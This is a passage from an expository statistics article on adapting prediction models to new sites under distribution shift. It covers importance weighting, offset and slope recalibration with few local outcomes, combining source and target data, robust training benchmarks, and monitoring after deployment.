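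Weighting is useful mainly when the model's formula is wrong. Suppose the true relation is y = x², source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and target inputs lie between 3 and 4. A straight line fitted to plenty of source data predicts 13.3 at x = 4, where the true value is 16. Weighting the fit to match the target inputs excludes source data below 3 and raises the prediction to 15.8. If the true relation were a straight line, both fits would approach it, and the unweighted fit would be less noisy. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) also identifies a wrong formula as the main reason to use weights.

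This may explain some of the mixed results in practice. Weighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80% in the employment experiment that over-represented young people, but left the blood-pressure model with a negative R².

Weighting the source data can't help when the source has no cases similar to the target's. In *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) simulated a source whose average on one input was four standard deviations from the target's. Their weighting method gave every source patient a weight of zero, so the model used only the target's own data. A site without outcome data can't fit a model to its own patients, and should decline to predict for patients whom the training data don't cover.

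### What the first few outcomes are worth

Once a site has measured m outcomes, it can predict their average for every new case. As with the training mean earlier, estimating the average from a sample raises its expected squared error, here from s² to s²(1 + 1/m), where s² is the variance of the outcomes at the site. Against the true target mean, the expected R² is therefore

1 − (1 + 1/m) = −1/m

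The transferred model from the earlier table, with predictions one standard deviation too high, had an R² of −0.36. Predicting the average of three local outcomes for every case has a slightly better expected R² of −0.33. If the outcomes are normally distributed, though, this average scores below −0.36 in about 30% of samples. In the maize study, predicting the average yield of the other four countries gave an R² of −2.12 in Nigeria. Using one randomly chosen Nigerian yield as the constant prediction would have had a better expected R² of −1.

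The local average can't tell one patient or field from another. If the transferred model ranks cases well, it is better to keep the model and correct its offset. The site calculates the average of outcome minus prediction over its m cases and adds this to every new prediction. With a correct slope, the remaining errors have a variance of (1 − r²)s², where r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Estimating the offset adds 1/m of this variance, so the expected R² is

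1 − (1 − r²)(1 + 1/m)

For r = 0.8 and five outcomes, this is 1 − 0.36 × 1.2 ≈ 0.57, close to the maximum of 0.64.

To correct the slope as well, the site regresses its outcomes on the predictions and uses the fitted line to convert new predictions. This can correct predictions that vary too much or too little, but it requires estimating a second number. The table compares these options with discarding the model and fitting a new linear regression to local data. It assumes that inputs and predictions are normally distributed and that the new regression would also reach 0.64 with unlimited data.

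| Local outcomes | Local average | Transferred model, offset corrected | Transferred model, offset and slope corrected | New local regression with ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.33 | 0.52 | – | – |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.57 | 0.35 | – |
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | – |
| 20 | −0.05 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 50 | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The offset column depends on three assumptions:

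- The model's slope is already correct. If the predictions vary twice as much as they should, as in the row of the earlier table with an R² of zero, correcting only the offset from ten outcomes gives −0.10. Correcting the slope too gives 0.55.
- The cases are independent. If the five outcomes come from one ward and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the offset is as uncertain as if it came from 1.7 independent patients, and the expected R² falls from 0.57 to 0.42.
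- The local sample is unbiased. If a hospital measures outcomes only for its sickest patients, the correction may fit them and be wrong for everyone else.

Correcting an offset that is close to zero makes predictions slightly worse because it adds noise. In this example, with five outcomes, the correction improves predictions on average only if the true offset is larger than √(0.36/5) ≈ 0.27 standard deviations.

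### How much data recalibration takes in practice

For predicted probabilities, the offset correction adds a constant to the log-odds, and the slope correction multiplies them by a second constant. Ma and colleagues compared both with refitting the whole model, using a score that estimates whether a student has attempted suicide in the past year. They fitted the score to the 2015 survey and applied it to the next four, using 68,682 students in all.

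The score ranked students equally well throughout, with an AUC between 0.852 and 0.860, and its calibration slope stayed close to 1. But the predicted risks were too high on average in three of the four later surveys. In 2017 the calibration intercept was −0.27, so students with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 8%.

Ma and colleagues then drew random samples of 250 to 4,000 students from each later survey, used them to update the score, and tested the updated score on students from other sampling areas. They repeated this 50 times. They called the calibration close if the intercept was within 0.10 of zero and the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. The table shows the range across the four surveys for samples of 1,000 students.

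| Update | Repetitions with close calibration | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Offset only | 76–88% | 0.850–0.859 |
| Offset and slope | 66–84% | 0.848–0.857 |
| All coefficients refitted | 22–70% | 0.842–0.847 |

With 2,000 students, the offset correction calibrated the model closely in 92% to 100% of repetitions. With only 250, refitting lowered the median AUC by about 0.04, and the offset correction did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. A sample of 250 contained about 19 to 27 students who reported an attempt, too few to estimate a full set of coefficients. These samples are much larger than the five outcomes in the invented example because most students report no attempt, so each answer gives little information about the average risk.

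These percentages are probably too favourable for a single correction. Each repetition combined the predictions from five corrections based on partly different samples, so their errors partly cancelled out. The study also covers only change over time within one country, and its slopes were almost right, which favours correcting only the offset.

In 2021 the original score was already well calibrated, and updating it with small samples only added noise. Fitting a model to the immediately preceding survey did not guarantee close calibration either, as only one of three such models met the rule for it.

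Many hospitals have fewer cases than guidelines recommend for recalibrating a model. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a score for unplanned readmission at an urban academic hospital in Tennessee and two smaller hospitals in mainly rural areas. Under a standard guideline, the smaller hospitals needed 16,461 and 15,299 cases for local recalibration, but had 3,187 and 905. Recalibrating with the available cases brought the predictions closer to the ideal, although the results varied more from year to year. A site can therefore try a correction with fewer cases than recommended, but it should report how uncertain the correction is.

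Pooling the three hospitals gave almost the same calibration as using the urban hospital alone, because that hospital supplied 88% to 97% of the cases. Brown and colleagues also resampled the local cases until they reached the recommended number. This worked at the larger of the other two hospitals but not at the smaller one, which had 905 cases. Resampling copies existing cases and adds no new outcomes, so it can bring a sample up to the recommended number without making the correction more certain.

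A local correction also requires deciding what counts as local. *Against reflexive recalibration* points out that patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris, so a single correction for all of England could be wrong in both English regions. The article cautions against recalibrating automatically, and the cause of an error matters. If predictions are too high because a laboratory reports in the wrong units, an offset correction will hide the mistake until someone fixes the units, and the predictions will then be too low.

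### Fitting source and target data together

When the relation between inputs and outcome differs between sites, correcting two numbers may not be enough. Elayan and colleagues simulated this situation with a large source sample and a target sample that made up a quarter of the data but was large enough to meet sample-size guidelines by itself. They ran each scenario 200 times. The table shows the calibration slope (ideally 1) when the inputs, the average risk and the effect of one input all differed between the two populations.

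| Method | Median slope | Range containing 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on target only | 0.73 | 0.54–0.95 |
| Fit on both, correct the offset in the target | 0.75 | 0.67–0.83 |
| Fit on both, correct offset and slope in the target | 0.95 | 0.72–1.24 |
| Fit on both, with more weight on source patients who resemble the target's | 0.81 | 0.69–0.93 |

Correcting the slope gave the best average but also the widest range. Elayan and colleagues favour the weighted fit when nobody knows which shift is present, because its performance was always close to the best. That is reasonable for a cautious user, but the weights depend only on the inputs, so they can't correct for an input that affects the outcome differently at the source and the target. Source data are most useful when the target has few cases. Without any shift, adding them raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.04 at the smallest sample size and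 by less than 0.01 when the sample was four times as large.

Adding a few target cases to a large source sample changes very little. Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data*, using models that predict how long people remain free of an event. Their method fits separate models to each source site, to all sites pooled and to the target. It then averages the predictions, using target outcomes to set each model's weight.

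The simulation had four source sites with 1,500 people each, two of which resembled the target. Error was the squared difference between the predicted and true survival curves, added up over time. When the two groups of sites differed moderately, a model fitted only to 25 people from the target had an error of 0.028, compared with 0.016 when source data were also used. With 150 people from the target, the errors were 0.008 and 0.006, so the source data helped much less.

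The pooled model barely improved with target data, because 150 people are only 2.4% of a pool of 6,150. Without any target outcomes, however, the combination had no advantage, because outcomes are needed to identify the similar sites that it should weight more heavily. At the largest difference between sites, the combination's error was 0.103, compared with 0.080 for the pooled model.

Bayly and colleagues also predicted progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia, using 1,850 people at ten US research centres. With up to 100 people from the target centre, the combination had a lower error than the pooled model at six centres. At one of these, its error fell from 0.147 to 0.124, while the pooled model's was about 0.141. The two had about the same error at three centres, and the pooled model was better at one. These comparisons are uncertain because each test used only 30% of a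 centre's participants, or about 37 to 74 people.

The paper attributes the gains to having a similar centre among the sources, but its results support this only weakly. The centre with the closest match gained little, and one with no close match improved. Even a small target sample can be slow to collect for outcomes like dementia, because participants must be followed for years.

Even 32 outcomes can be useful with other methods. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, trained models in one US state and applied them in another, in 7,650 combinations. They converted each person's data into text, used a language model to turn the text into numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They then continued training the network on 32 people from the target state. In the task of predicting public health insurance,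 this improved performance by 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 cases with the worst shifts. Continued training starts from what the source model learned, whereas the refit with 250 students that Ma and colleagues found harmful discarded it.

Zeng and colleagues also tested how to divide 64 target outcomes. On two of three datasets, training on 32 and choosing the settings with the other 32 worked better than using all 64 to choose the settings.

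### Whether robust training methods help

Some training methods are designed to make a model work in new domains without using data from them. For example, some minimise the error in the worst training domain instead of the average error across domains, and others are designed to find features that behave alike in all domains. If these methods worked reliably, fewer models would need repair at new sites.

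*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, from hospital readmission to voting. No method consistently beat ordinary boosted trees. The robust methods often had a smaller gap between source and target accuracy, but mainly because they were less accurate in the source. A model that falls from 80% to 75% is more accurate in the target than one that falls from 74% to 73%, although its gap is five times as large.

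Later work has not changed this picture much. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reviews tests on images and other data and concludes that well-tuned ordinary training is hard to beat. It also cites a study of ten datasets in which adding target inputs without outcomes often did not improve results. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) starts from the same finding. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints older results on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Ordinary training was 85.5% accurate, and ten specialised methods ranged from 82.6% to 86.3%. Only two of them did better than ordinary training, both by less than one percentage point.

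Models pretrained on many tables are a newer alternative. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on three of the TableShift tasks, although two of the models were too demanding to run on the largest task. They report that AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 in the new domain. The models they classed as pretrained on real data had the highest scores in both domains, but lost no less than the others. They are inconsistent about whether every model lost accuracy on every task, since they also mention a few small gains. They didn't test boosted trees, so their results don't show whether pretrained models are a better choice than boosted trees for a new site.

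Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, trained such a model on artificial tables, half of which combine data from several related domains, with shifts in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. The model had the best average rank on all eleven groups of ordinary benchmarks in the comparison. None of these benchmarks measures accuracy at a new site, so it isn't yet clear whether this kind of training makes a model more robust to domain shift.

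For now, it makes sense to choose the model that predicts best on held-out sites, however it was trained, and to put the remaining effort into collecting outcome data at the new site.

### Where to collect new data

If the problem is coverage, new cases should come from the range of inputs where data is sparse. In the earlier hospital example, the 2,000 patients included 40 at each year of age around 60 but only 5 at each year around 90. Raising the number of 90-year-olds from 5 to 40 would take 14,000 more patients if they were enrolled at random, but only 35 if 90-year-olds were enrolled directly.

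If P(Y|X) has changed, more source patients won't help, and the outcomes must come from the target. A random sample is the safest start because it gives an unbiased offset and an estimate of the error. Including many cases with very low and very high predictions gives a more precise slope from the same number of cases. For example, if half the cases are 1.5 standard deviations below the average prediction and half are 1.5 above, the slope is as precise as it would be with 2.25 times as many random cases. This works only if the relation between predictions and outcomes is close to a straight line, because the sample has no cases with predictions near the average.

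When an outcome is rare, a site may collect extra cases that have it, but it must record how it selected patients. If a hospital includes every infected patient but only one in ten of the others, the log-odds of infection in the sample are too high by ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and an offset correction fitted without adjusting for this will greatly overestimate the risk. Weighting each uninfected patient by 10 removes the bias.

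If staff at a new site don't know which type of shift they face, they should start with a random sample of the site's cases and use it to split the loss of accuracy into the part due to a change in the inputs (covariate shift) and the part due to a change in how the outcome depends on them (conditional shift).

### Choosing an action and monitoring it

Before adopting a correction, the site should test it on outcomes that weren't used to estimate it. With only 20 outcomes, the site can leave out one at a time, estimate the correction from the other 19 and predict the one left out. Comparing the errors with those from predicting the average of the other 19 shows whether the model is worth keeping. The simplest correction that addresses the observed error is a good default. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* notes that when a model still ranks patients well, simple recalibration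 can often improve its calibration about as much as more complex revisions.

After deployment, the site should keep collecting outcomes from a random sample of cases and track the average error, the slope and the correlation separately. Ma and colleagues recommend a check at every new survey and after any change in the questionnaire, sampling or coding. A hospital would do the same after introducing a new device, laboratory method or admission policy. The sample size limits how small a drift the check can detect. If a blood-pressure model's typical error is 18.7 mmHg, the average error over 100 patients has a standard error of about 1.9 mmHg, so a drift of 1 mmHg would usually go unnoticed. When the check does detect a drift, the site should investigate before updating the model, because with enough cases even a harmless error is statistically significant. In medicine, predictions may also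 seem too high because staff acted on them and prevented the outcome.

| What the site observes | What to do |
|---|---|
| It records an input in different units or defines it differently | Harmonise the input before using the model |
| It has no outcomes, and its mix of cases differs but the source covers it | Consider reweighting, and check the effective number of cases |
| It has no outcomes, and some cases are unlike any in the source | Decline to predict for those cases, and collect outcomes for them |
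| Predictions correlate well with outcomes but are too high or too low on average | Correct the offset |
| Predictions correlate well but vary too much or too little | Correct the offset and slope, if there are enough outcomes to estimate both |
| Errors are large only for thinly covered inputs | Collect more cases with those inputs, preferably at the site itself |
| Errors are large even for familiar inputs, and corrections don't remove them | Collect more target outcomes, then fit source and target data together or fit a local model |
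| Predictions have almost no correlation with outcomes | Use the local average for now, and look for missing inputs |
| The corrected model predicts worse than the local average on reserved outcomes | Use the local average |
| The model's errors are small enough for the decision it supports | Leave it unchanged and keep monitoring |
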